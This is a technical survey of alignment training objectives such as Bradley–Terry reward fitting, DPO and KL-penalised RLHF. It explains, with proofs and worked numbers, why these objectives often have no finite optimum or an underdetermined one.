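# Alignment training objectives that have no finite optimum

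## What it means for a training objective to have no optimum

A training objective assigns a single number to each setting of a model's parameters. Training searches for the setting that makes this number lowest, if it is a loss, or highest, if it is a reward. Textbook examples have such a setting. A straight line fitted to points by least squares, for instance, has one best slope, and any competent optimiser will reach it. Several of the objectives that developers use to align language models with what people want have no best finite setting. The loss keeps falling as some quantity inside the model grows without limit. This happens in fitting reward models to human comparisons, in methods that train directly on those comparisons, in plain reward maximisation, and in training that raises or lowers the likelihood of given texts.

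### One labelled comparison

An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair; the preferred response is the winner, the other the loser. Suppose a model gives each response a score, and let the margin m be the winner's score minus the loser's. The usual loss for such a pair is

ln(1 + e^(−m)).

When the two scores are equal, the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The loss is 0.127 at m = 2, 0.0067 at m = 5, and 0.000045 at m = 10. Its slope, −1/(1 + e^m), is negative at every finite m, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The infimum, or greatest lower bound, is zero, which the loss approaches arbitrarily closely but does not reach at any finite margin. The loss therefore has no finite minimiser, meaning no finite parameter values at which it is lowest.

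The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y) and that the first of two responses beats the second with probability

e^(r(y₁)) / (e^(r(y₁)) + e^(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic function. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the algebra: divide top and bottom by the winner's exponential, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, and ln(1 + e^(−m)) drops out. The network that supplies the scores is a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together.

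The margin grows without limit because of the label, not because of a fault in the optimiser. A single label records one win in one contest, a frequency of 100 per cent, and a Bradley–Terry probability equals 1 only at an infinite margin. If five annotators had judged the same pair and split four to one, the average loss would have a finite minimum at m = ln 4, about 1.39, where the predicted probability is 0.8. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the true probability of preferring the first response is η, the best margin is the log-odds ln(η/(1 − η)), which they set to +∞ when η = 1. Agreement of 90 per cent corresponds to a margin of 2.2, 99 per cent to 4.6, and 99.9 per cent to 6.9. Labels are often unanimous simply because each pair has only one. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata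 for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets hold one pair per prompt, with one label on it. When one network is trained on many pairs, whether all the margins can grow together depends on whether some setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly. Data for which such a setting exists are called separable.

The same loss also leaves the individual scores underdetermined. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 7 to both doesn't change it. In the four-to-one example, the best margin is a single finite value, but infinitely many pairs of scores produce it. This defect is easy to confuse with a missing minimum, but a loss can have either one or both.

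### Policies, logits and the boundary

A policy, written π, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The network does not output these probabilities directly. It outputs logits, scores that can be any real number, and the softmax function converts them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(y) = e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_y′).

Softmax gives three responses with logits 2, 1 and 0 probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering the third logit to −10 cuts its probability to about 0.0000045. An exponential is always positive, so finite logits give every response a probability above zero. Real models apply softmax to one token at a time and multiply the probabilities along the response, but the product is still positive.

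The policies that give at least one response a probability of exactly 0 form the boundary. They are valid probability distributions, but a softmax with finite logits cannot produce them. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) presents the softmax parameterisation alongside a "direct" one, in which the parameters are the probabilities themselves and can be zero. The paper describes both as able to represent any policy, but softmax can represent boundary policies only in the limit.

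### Reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r and then train the policy to score well on it without straying far from where it started. The starting point is the reference policy π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π, and the positive coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

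KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The order matters. This is the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little rearranging turns the whole objective into β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as an update: π_ref is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π_r is the posterior.

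Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives the first a probability of 0.731. At β = 0.1, it gives 0.99995, which is extreme but corresponds to a logit gap of exactly 10. As long as the rewards are finite, β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability, the optimal policy also gives every response some probability. This is because the slope of the reverse KL penalty is infinite where a response's probability reaches zero, so restoring a small enough amount of probability to that response always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward. The size of the penalty doesn't explain this, since moving from 50/50 to 100/0 raises the reverse KL by only 0.693.

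### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it by running the solution above backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The first term, read off the policy itself, is the implicit reward. The second involves Z, which is expensive to compute for a language model but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences of reward, so Z cancels. Writing π for the policy in training, w for the winner and l for the loser, the margin becomes

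m = β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)),

and the DPO loss is once more ln(1 + e^(−m)), averaged over the pairs. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, hence with every margin at 0 and the loss at 0.693.

The RLHF objective has a fixed, finite reward and a KL penalty that counteracts it. The DPO loss has no KL term, and β remains only as a multiplier inside the margin. Training now fits the reward, and for a pair with a single label, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. Jian and Yang (2026) accordingly give the optimal margin of standard DPO as +∞ in *TPO*. Whatever β is, an infinite margin sends the loser's probability to zero relative to the winner's, which pushes the policy to the boundary. As Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, changing β can change how fast the policy approaches this limit, but not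 the limit itself.

### Three ways to lack a finite optimum

An objective can fail to have a finite optimum in three ways.

(a) **Unattained infimum.** The loss is bounded below, but no finite parameters reach the bound. Example: ln(1 + e^(−m)) on one labelled pair.

(b) **The optimum is on the boundary.** A best policy exists among probability distributions, but it gives some response probability 0, which finite logits can approach but never reach. For example, suppose the objective is to maximise expected reward, with no KL penalty, over two responses worth 1 and 0. The best policy always chooses the first response, which would require an infinite gap between the two logits.

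(c) The objective is **unbounded**, so it has no finite limiting value. For example, if training minimises ln π(y) for an unwanted text y, the objective falls towards −∞ as π(y) goes to 0.

When the optimum lies on the boundary, we can still identify the policy that training approaches. In the example, the best policy produces the first response every time. A logit gap of 5 gives an expected reward of 0.9933 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, but the reward reaches 1 only when the first response has probability 1. Korbak and colleagues describe the general case as collapse onto the single highest-scoring response. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when several responses tie for the top score, any distribution over only those responses is equally good. The optimum can therefore be underdetermined in this case too.

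A reward model fitted to one labelled pair has no such limit, because no actual reward model can have an infinite score gap. DPO is harder to classify. Over finite logits, it belongs under (a). But if an infinite margin counts as a loss of zero, too many boundary policies attain the bound. Any policy that never produces the losing response does so, whether it produces the winning one 90 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent.

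The unbounded case differs from the other two in how strongly the objective rewards further change. Each tenfold cut in π(y) lowers ln π(y) by 2.3, so a cut from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion counts for exactly as much as a cut from one in ten to one in a hundred. A single factor in DPO's gradient separates it from an unbounded objective. For one pair, a step of gradient descent follows the direction that raises ln π(w) and lowers ln π(l), multiplied by the weight β·σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. Without the factor σ(−m), this would be the gradient of β times ln π(w) − ln π(l), which has no upper bound. Rafailov and colleagues mention a naive probability-ratio objective of this sort, which their weighting is meant to improve on.

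### Why the stopping point matters

Every training run ends, so it produces a finite model even when the objective has no finite optimum. The details of the run then affect the result however long it lasts, whereas with a unique finite optimum they matter less as the run gets longer. For the single labelled pair, if m starts at 0 and moves downhill on the loss in very small steps, the margin satisfies m + e^m = t + 1, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The margin is 2.18 at t = 10, 4.57 at t = 100 and 6.90 at t = 1,000, which means predicting that people prefer the winner 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. These predictions all come from the same one label and differ only because the optimiser ran for different lengths of time. With the four-to-one split, all sufficiently long runs would predict 80 per cent.

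At m = 5 the loss is only 0.0067, but increasing the margin further can still change the policy substantially. Under DPO with β = 0.1, going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 and multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by e^50, roughly 5 × 10²¹. This factor is so large because response probabilities are products over many tokens. Spread over 200 tokens, it is about 1.28 per token, but the combined effect is still a large change in the model's behaviour on that pair.

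Practitioners have adapted to the lack of a finite optimum by limiting training, mostly without saying so. Lambert reports that developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) list early stopping, which means ending training before the loss has converged, as an extra form of regularisation for DPO. Hu and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of updates restricts training to the policies it can reach in that many steps, and that minimising the DPO loss may then no longer give the same policy as the RLHF objective from which the loss was derived.

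## Proofs about fitting rewards to comparisons

A single pair of responses has a finite best margin once each response has won at least one vote. But developers fit a reward model to many pairs at once, so the margins depend on each other. Statisticians know exactly when a finite best fit exists in that setting. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit this result to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957.

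### Ford's condition

Comparisons among a set of items, such as several responses to one prompt, can be represented as a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. The graph is strongly connected if a chain of arrows leads from every item to every other. Ford's theorem states that finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores exist, and are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them, exactly when the graph is strongly connected. This condition means that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Ford worked with the exponentials of the scores, and Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, carry the result over to the scores themselves.

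*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives Ford's argument for why the condition is necessary. Suppose some group G has never lost to an outsider. Raising every score in G by the same amount doesn't change the margins within G or among the outsiders. Every comparison between the groups was a win for G, so those margins all grow and the loss falls. This works from any finite scores, so no finite scores minimize the loss. If G and the outsiders have never been compared, raising G's scores doesn't change the loss. A minimum may then exist, but the data don't determine one group's scores relative to the other's.

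For the opposite direction, suppose the graph of k items is strongly connected, and let D be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A chain of wins leads from the lowest-scored item to the highest-scored one in at most k − 1 steps. The score rises by D along this chain, so in at least one step the winner's score is at least D/(k − 1) below the loser's. That comparison adds at least ln(1 + e^(D/(k−1))) to the total loss, which is more than D/(k − 1). The loss therefore grows without limit as the scores spread out, so the search for a minimum can be restricted to a closed, bounded range, where a continuous function reaches its lowest value.

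Uniqueness follows because the curve ln(1 + e^(−m)) bends upwards at every m. If two settings tied for the lowest loss, the setting halfway between them would have a lower loss, unless every compared pair had the same margin in both. In a connected graph, equal margins mean that the two settings differ only by a constant. Hunter shows that uniqueness requires only that comparisons link all the items, whoever won them, while existence also requires wins in both directions.

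### Three responses

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If A, B and C have scores s, 0 and −s, the total logistic loss is 2.08 at s = 0, 0.75 at s = 1 and 0.013 at s = 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as s grows. Because A never loses a comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss, so no finite scores minimise it.

Now add one win of C over A. The arrows form a cycle, and a finite fit must exist. The data look the same if we swap A with C and reverse every result, so the best scores have the form a, 0, −a. Setting the slope of the loss to zero and writing x for e^a gives

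x³ − x − 2 = 0,

which has the solution x ≈ 1.521. The scores are therefore about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. A beats B with fitted probability 0.603 and beats C with probability 0.698.

Butler and Whelan (2000) recall in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, at the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This gives a way to check the fit above. A has two wins from three contests, and its fitted win probabilities, 0.603, 0.698 and 0.698, sum to 2.00. Before the extra label, A had won both of its contests, and no finite scores could fit that record because they would always give A fewer than two expected wins.

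One contradictory label has made all three gaps finite, including B's gaps to A and C, although neither of those pairs has a contradictory record. This result depends on which pair the label contradicts. If the extra label had been a win of B over A, then A and B would have had equal rewards, and C's reward would have gone to −∞ because C would still have had no wins.

### Separation and overlap

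*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the reward is such a sum, r(y) = θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of the response's features and θ is a list of their weights. The loss then depends on a labelled pair only through the difference vector d = φ(w) − φ(l), and the pair's margin is θ·d. Free Bradley–Terry scores are the special case in which each item has its own feature.

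In 1984, Albert and Anderson established when the maximum likelihood estimate exists for logistic regression. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) summarises the three cases, which for preference pairs are as follows.

- Complete separation: some θ gives every pair a positive margin.
- Quasi-complete separation: no θ does that, but some θ gives at least one pair a positive margin and none a negative one.
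- Overlap: every θ that ranks some pair correctly ranks another one wrongly.

A finite minimiser exists only under overlap. The reason is the same as in Ford's theorem: if the data separate, adding a multiple of the separating θ to any finite weights raises some margins and lowers none. (A θ that leaves every margin at zero is harmless to existence. It makes the weights underdetermined.)

Butler and Whelan describe these cases in terms of the graph of wins. A connected graph with no cycles means complete separation, a strongly connected graph means overlap, and a graph that has cycles but is not strongly connected means quasi-complete separation. The three-response example can produce all three cases.

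| Recorded wins | Case | Infimum of the total loss | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | Complete separation | 0, not reached | Every gap infinite |
| The same, plus B over A | Quasi-complete separation | 1.39, not reached | A and B level, C infinitely far below |
| The same, plus C over A | Overlap | 2.57, reached | 0.42, 0, −0.42 |

In the quasi-complete case, the loss levels off well above zero while a gap between scores is still growing, so a training loss that has settled at a positive value does not show that the scores have settled. The two defects can also occur together. If A has beaten B and C, and B and C have never been compared, A's lead over each is infinite, and Butler and Whelan class the fitted probability that B beats C as arbitrary.

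### Why preference data usually separate

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) notes that the label in human-annotated preference data is always 1, because the format puts the winner first. With one such pair per prompt, the graph of wins consists of isolated arrows. If every response had its own free score, Ford's condition would fail for every prompt and every margin would diverge.

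Asking annotators to rank more responses per prompt doesn't by itself make the optimum finite. One ranking of four responses yields six comparisons but no cycle. Hunter proves that the same condition governs a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. The condition failed in his own example, the 2002 NASCAR season, even though it had 36 races with 43 drivers in each. Four drivers came last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before a finite fit existed.

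Only parameters shared between pairs can produce overlap in data of this kind, and a large model has too many parameters for sharing to produce it. Suppose n pairs have linearly independent difference vectors d, which requires at least n features. Then some θ satisfies θ·d = 1 for every pair, so every margin is 1. This holds for any labels, because reversing a label only flips the sign of its difference vector, and the vectors stay linearly independent. Multiplying θ by t makes every margin t, and the loss goes to zero as t grows.

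For a neural network, "effective parameters" here means the number of independent ways training can change the margins. The argument still works if only the layer that outputs the reward is linear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this layer often sits on top of the rest of the network. If it is linear and the network ever ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up the layer's weights increases every margin, so no finite setting of the network can be optimal.

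The data can become separable well before the features outnumber the pairs. Candès and Sur cite Cover's result that when labels are coin flips, the data almost surely separate once the number of features exceeds half the number of observations, provided both are large. They then prove that this threshold is lower when labels depend on the features, and that it falls to zero as the signal grows without bound, so cleaner preferences make a finite fit rarer. The change at the threshold is abrupt. In simulations with 4,000 observations where 90 per cent of outcomes went one way, a finite fit existed in every run with a feature-to-observation ratio below 0.24 and in none above 0.28; the theoretical threshold is 0.255.

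These proofs assume fixed features with a Gaussian distribution, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends them to the wider family of elliptical distributions. A network that adjusts its features to the labels during training fits neither assumption. But adjusting them gives it more ways to separate the pairs, so the thresholds for fixed features probably understate the problem.

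### The three-armed bandit

Infinite margins matter more because they can favor the worse option, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows with a small example. The example is a bandit, which is a choice among fixed options, called arms, each with its own reward. The three arms have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and Bradley–Terry probabilities generate the labels. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once.

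The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 give a fitted gap close to 1, typically within about 0.07. The true gap between arms 1 and 3 is also 1, but a single comparison always gives an infinite fitted gap. Arm 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, which makes the gap +∞. Otherwise arm 3 wins, the gap is −∞, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward always chooses arm 3 and gets zero reward.

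Their Theorem 2.2 turns the example into a lower bound. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted rewards on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any chosen constant. In the proof, each comparison is between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n and between arms 1 and 2 otherwise. Arms 1 and 3 are compared exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and arm 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Both happen with probability above 0.09, and the fit then gives arm 3 an infinite score, although arm 1 would usually beat it in fresh comparisons. Zhu and colleagues add that this probability can approach 1 with more arms.

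The figure of 0.09 is conservative for the loss. An infinite gap in favour of arm 1 also makes the expected loss infinite, because arm 3 would still win 27 per cent of fresh comparisons, so the argument gives at least 0.36. The 0.09 figure is correct for the damage to the policy, which occurs only when arm 3 wins.

However, the result that the excess loss is "more than any chosen constant" applies to the exact minimiser, which no training run reaches. Only one in n of the fresh comparisons is between arms 1 and 3, so with n = 1,000 and a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, the excess loss is about 0.007. An excess of 1 would require a gap of well over a thousand. For a run of ordinary length, the wrong choice of arm is the more serious result. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions.

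### When a finite fit is likely

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons, n, goes to infinity, provided the arms and the probability of drawing each pair stay fixed. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result. The share of comparisons that each item wins against another converges to the true probability, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the expected loss is lowest when the fitted probabilities equal the true ones. Theorem 2.2 doesn't contradict this, because its construction makes comparisons between arms 1 and 3 rarer as n grows, so about one occurs however large the dataset is.

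Other results cover a growing number of items. Bong and Rinaldo show that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d for d items, or at most 2 per cent for 10,000 items. Their theorem requires the comparisons to link the items tightly enough, and it weights each comparison by σ(m)σ(−m), where m is the true gap between the two items. That weight is 0.25 for equally matched items and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Comparisons with a large gap get little weight because they seldom produce the upsets that close a cycle.

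*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) contains the most recent result. It assumes that each pair of items is compared with some probability, which may differ between pairs, and that the true scores stay within a bounded range. Let n be the number of items and p the smallest of these probabilities. If np grows faster than (log n)², then the probability that a finite, unique fit exists tends to 1, and the fit's largest error tends to zero. Roughly, each item must be compared with more and more others as the number of items grows. For 10,000 items, (log n)² is about 85, but the theorem concerns rates of growth and doesn't show that 85 is enough.

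In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared with only one other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points to a use of the same formula that fits the theorems much better, which is ranking language models by people's votes. There the items are whole models, and each can take part in many comparisons. Theorems about reward models often obtain a finite fit by assuming instead that the rewards lie within a known bound. Bong and Rinaldo note that a best fit always exists with such a bound. But if the data separate, that fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, and the bound determines how large the margins are.

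### When disagreement restores a finite fit

Disagreement among annotators keeps the margins finite only if it shows up in the dataset as wins in both directions. Suppose annotators prefer the first response 73 per cent of the time, as with arms 1 and 3. Five independent labels all agree with probability 0.21, ten with probability 0.04 and twenty with probability 0.002. If the true rate is 95 per cent, ten labels still all agree 60 per cent of the time. With only one label per pair, the margins still diverge, though noise can reverse their direction.

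A dataset can contain many contradictory comparisons and still have no finite fit. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four items and seven comparisons. Items 1 and 2 split their three contests two to one, as do items 4 and 3. In the only other comparison, item 1 beats item 4. Six of the seven labels come from pairs with a mixed record, but the seventh pushes the fitted rewards of items 1 and 2 infinitely far above those of items 3 and 4. Yan shows this by adding ε wins in each direction to every compared pair. As ε shrinks from 1 to 0.001, the fitted odds of item 1 against item 2 approach 2 to 1, while its odds against item 4 rise from 2 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1.

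With shared features, the comparisons overlap if and only if the difference vectors, each multiplied by some positive number, can add up to exactly zero. A pair that appears with both labels meets this condition because d and −d cancel, and a cycle of three responses also meets it. Near-contradictions don't meet it. For example, two similar prompts with opposite labels might have difference vectors (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01). These vectors almost cancel, but weights of (0, 100) give both pairs a margin of 1. A flexible model can use any small difference between two prompts in this way.

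When two labels disagree about the same pair, no model can match both, however many parameters it has, so the best margin for that pair is finite. The disagreement doesn't limit the margins of other pairs unless they depend on that one. If developers collect repeated labels for a fifth of the prompts and the annotators disagree on every one, a sufficiently flexible model will have finite best margins on those prompts, but its margins on the rest will still diverge.

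## Proofs about direct preference losses

DPO defines its reward in terms of the policy, so data that push a reward gap to infinity also push the policy to the boundary, where some responses have zero probability. Some theorems show that the DPO loss has no finite optimum and others show that it has exactly one, because they make different assumptions about the data.

### When one response always wins

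Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a formula for the policy that is optimal for both RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For a prompt with only two possible responses, the formula is short. Let P be the probability that people prefer the first response. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln(P/(1 − P)), and the optimal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are

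(reference odds) × (P/(1 − P))^(1/β).

Suppose the reference odds are even and β is 10, which is large. If P = 0.99, the optimal odds are only 1.6 to 1. If P = 0.999999, they are 4 to 1, so the KL penalty still keeps the policy fairly close to the reference, even though people almost never choose the second response. At P = 1, the reward gap is infinite and remains infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy never produces the second response, whatever β is.

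Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to certain. This happens because the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds of P, the probability that one is preferred to the other, and log-odds have no upper limit. The gap grows by about 1 when P rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and by about 1 again when P rises from 0.99 to 0.996.

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy for these preferences produces the first response 80 per cent of the time. With only a single label, the optimal policy gives the rejected response probability zero, and one time in five that is the response most people prefer.

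β still matters at any finite margin. At m = 5, the winner's odds against the loser have grown by a factor of e^(5/β) since the start of training. That factor is 1.6 for β = 10, about 148 for β = 1, and e^50 for β = 0.1. These three policies have the same training loss and behave very differently.

The reward stage of RLHF has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because reward models end up underfitted, with finite reward gaps. If reward training stops at a gap of 5, the optimal RLHF policy has odds of e^(5/β) times the reference odds, the same as DPO at m = 5. Longer policy training then only brings the RLHF policy closer to this finite optimum, while longer DPO training on the same pair keeps raising the odds.

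### Optimal policies that rarely produce the winners

When only two responses are possible, removing all probability from the loser gives it to the winner. But a language model can produce a vast number of other responses, and the probability can go to those instead.

Fisch and colleagues prove that, for every β above zero, every global minimiser of the DPO loss makes the winner infinitely more likely than the loser in every preference pair (Proposition 1). They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Because no two pairs share a response, the margin between winner and loser can grow without bound in all pairs at once, and the total loss approaches zero only if it does. No finite parameters reach this minimum, so "global minimiser" here means a limiting policy on the boundary.

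Corollary 1 describes all of these limiting policies, provided the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is a global minimiser exactly when it gives every loser probability zero and every winner a probability above zero, however small. A policy that produces winners once in a billion responses, and otherwise text that appears nowhere in the dataset, is therefore as optimal as one that produces only winners.

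The same problem appears at finite parameters. Suppose there are three possible responses (a winner, a loser and one that is not in the data) and the reference policy produces them equally often. With β = 1, two policies compare as follows.

| | Winner | Loser | Unseen response | Winner's odds against loser | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 9 to 1 | 0.105 |
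| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.9899999 | 100,000 to 1 | 0.00001 |

Policy 2 has a loss about 10,000 times lower, although it produces the winner only 1 per cent of the time and almost always gives a response that nobody has evaluated. A smaller β narrows the difference, but Policy 2 still has the lower loss. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.589 for Policy 1 and 0.275 for Policy 2.

The corollary requires each winner to keep some probability because the margin is undefined when both responses have probability zero. But training can approach zero loss even as the winner's probability goes to zero. For example, if the loser's probability is always the square of the winner's, the margin grows without limit as both approach zero.

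The assumption that pairs share no responses matters more for the corollary than for the infinite margins. If A beats B and B beats C, the loss can still approach zero as A's odds against B and B's odds against C both grow without limit. B's probability must then go to zero, even though B won a comparison.

### One equation for two probabilities

Infinite margins are not the reason that unseen text can take over. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show this by using soft labels, which set the target probability for the winner at 1 − ε instead of 1, with ε between 0 and 0.5. The best margin is then finite, and the loss reaches its minimum whenever

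π(w) = η·π(l), where η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · π_ref(w)/π_ref(l).

This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, ε is 1/11, β is 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser, which makes η equal to 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and both are above their reference values. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it, and both are below. The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, but this is a slip, because it would make the ratio 5. The loss is 0.305 in both cases. The two probabilities can rise together only until they sum to 1, at about 0.952 and 0.048, but they can fall together to any level above zero.

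Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, their alternative to DPO. IPO has a finite target for the margin, but if one of three responses never appears in a comparison, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this defect likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to ln π(w) and ln π(l) doesn't change the DPO loss, and the probabilities of other responses make up the difference. To find where the defect comes from, they rewrite the loss for unlimited data. It has the same gradient as

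−β·E[s(y) ln π(y)] + ½·E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))].

Here s(y) is the average rate at which y wins, minus one half, and r is the implicit reward. The KL divergence compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), and doesn't depend on the labels. If the average covers every pair of possible responses, the KL term is zero only when π = π_ref, so it pulls all responses towards their reference probabilities, including those that nobody has labelled. Ordinary DPO averages the term over the labelled pairs only, so it depends only on each winner's odds against its loser and doesn't pull anything else towards its reference value.

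Guo and colleagues prove that restoring the full term, multiplied by a coefficient α, removes the underdetermination if an optimum exists. The ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is then the same value, C, for all unlabelled responses. For labelled responses, the ratio is above C if their score s is positive and below C if it is negative.

Their theorem does not guarantee that an optimum exists. For the three responses above, with one label and a full term that weights all three equally, a finite optimum exists under their condition only if α is greater than 1.125. At α = 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the winner a probability of 0.63, the loser 0.11 and the unseen response 0.26. At α = 1, the coefficient in the original loss, the modified loss falls towards −∞, although the loss was bounded below before the term was restored.

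The table below shows DPO with and without a finite optimum, and with and without underdetermination, for three possible responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| Comparisons | Finite optimum? | Optimal or limiting policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C, C over A | Yes | Only 0.48, 0.31, 0.21 |
| A against B, split four to one | Yes | Any policy with π(A) = 4π(B) |
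| A over B, B over C, A over C | No | Only 1, 0, 0 |
| A over B | No | Any policy with π(B) = 0 and π(A) above 0 |

In the last row, a limiting policy with π(A) = 0 is also possible if B's probability goes to zero faster than A's.

Several groups have reported that the probability of preferred responses falls during DPO training. Asadi and colleagues call underdetermination the root cause. Their equation shows that the loss allows this probability to either fall or rise, so the equation can't explain why training would move it in one direction rather than the other.

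### Minimisers that ignore the reference policy

The reference policy may have no influence on the optimum of the DPO loss, even though it appears in the loss. Hu and colleagues show that when each pair has a single label, the minimisers don't depend on π_ref at any positive, finite β. The reference only adds a constant, β ln(π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)), to the margin, and adding a constant to an infinite margin leaves it infinite. The condition in Fisch and colleagues' corollary likewise doesn't involve the reference probabilities. Hu and colleagues prove their result for f-DPO, a wider family of losses that replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward with another function that also goes to −∞ as a response's probability goes to zero.

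When annotators disagree about a pair, the optimal policy again depends on both π_ref and β. If five annotators split four to one, the optimal odds of the majority's choice over the other response are 4^(1/β) times the reference odds. With even reference odds, that means about a million to one at β = 0.1, 4 to 1 at β = 1, and 1.15 to 1 at β = 10. Hu and colleagues prove that, when preference probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy approaches π_ref as β grows and approaches the policy that always gives the highest-reward response as β goes to zero. Developers set β to choose a point between these extremes, but they can't do so with one label per pair, because the set of minimisers is then the same at every β.

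These results concern exact minimisers. An actual DPO run starts at the reference policy, so the policy it produces still depends on the reference.

### When DPO has exactly one optimum

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that if some finite reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, then the optimal DPO policy is the same as the optimal RLHF policy for that reward. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

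The proof matches each reward function r with its optimal RLHF policy π_r, whose DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r. Every policy that gives all responses some probability is the optimal policy for some reward function. When r minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, no such policy can have a lower DPO loss than π_r, because its reward function would then have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r. The paper assumes that a minimiser exists to exclude rewards that go to plus or minus infinity.

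Ford's condition for fitted rewards therefore also applies to DPO, provided that each response has its own parameter. If the graph of wins includes every response the policy can produce and is strongly connected, DPO has exactly one optimal policy. Ford's theorem determines the scores only up to an added constant, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy.

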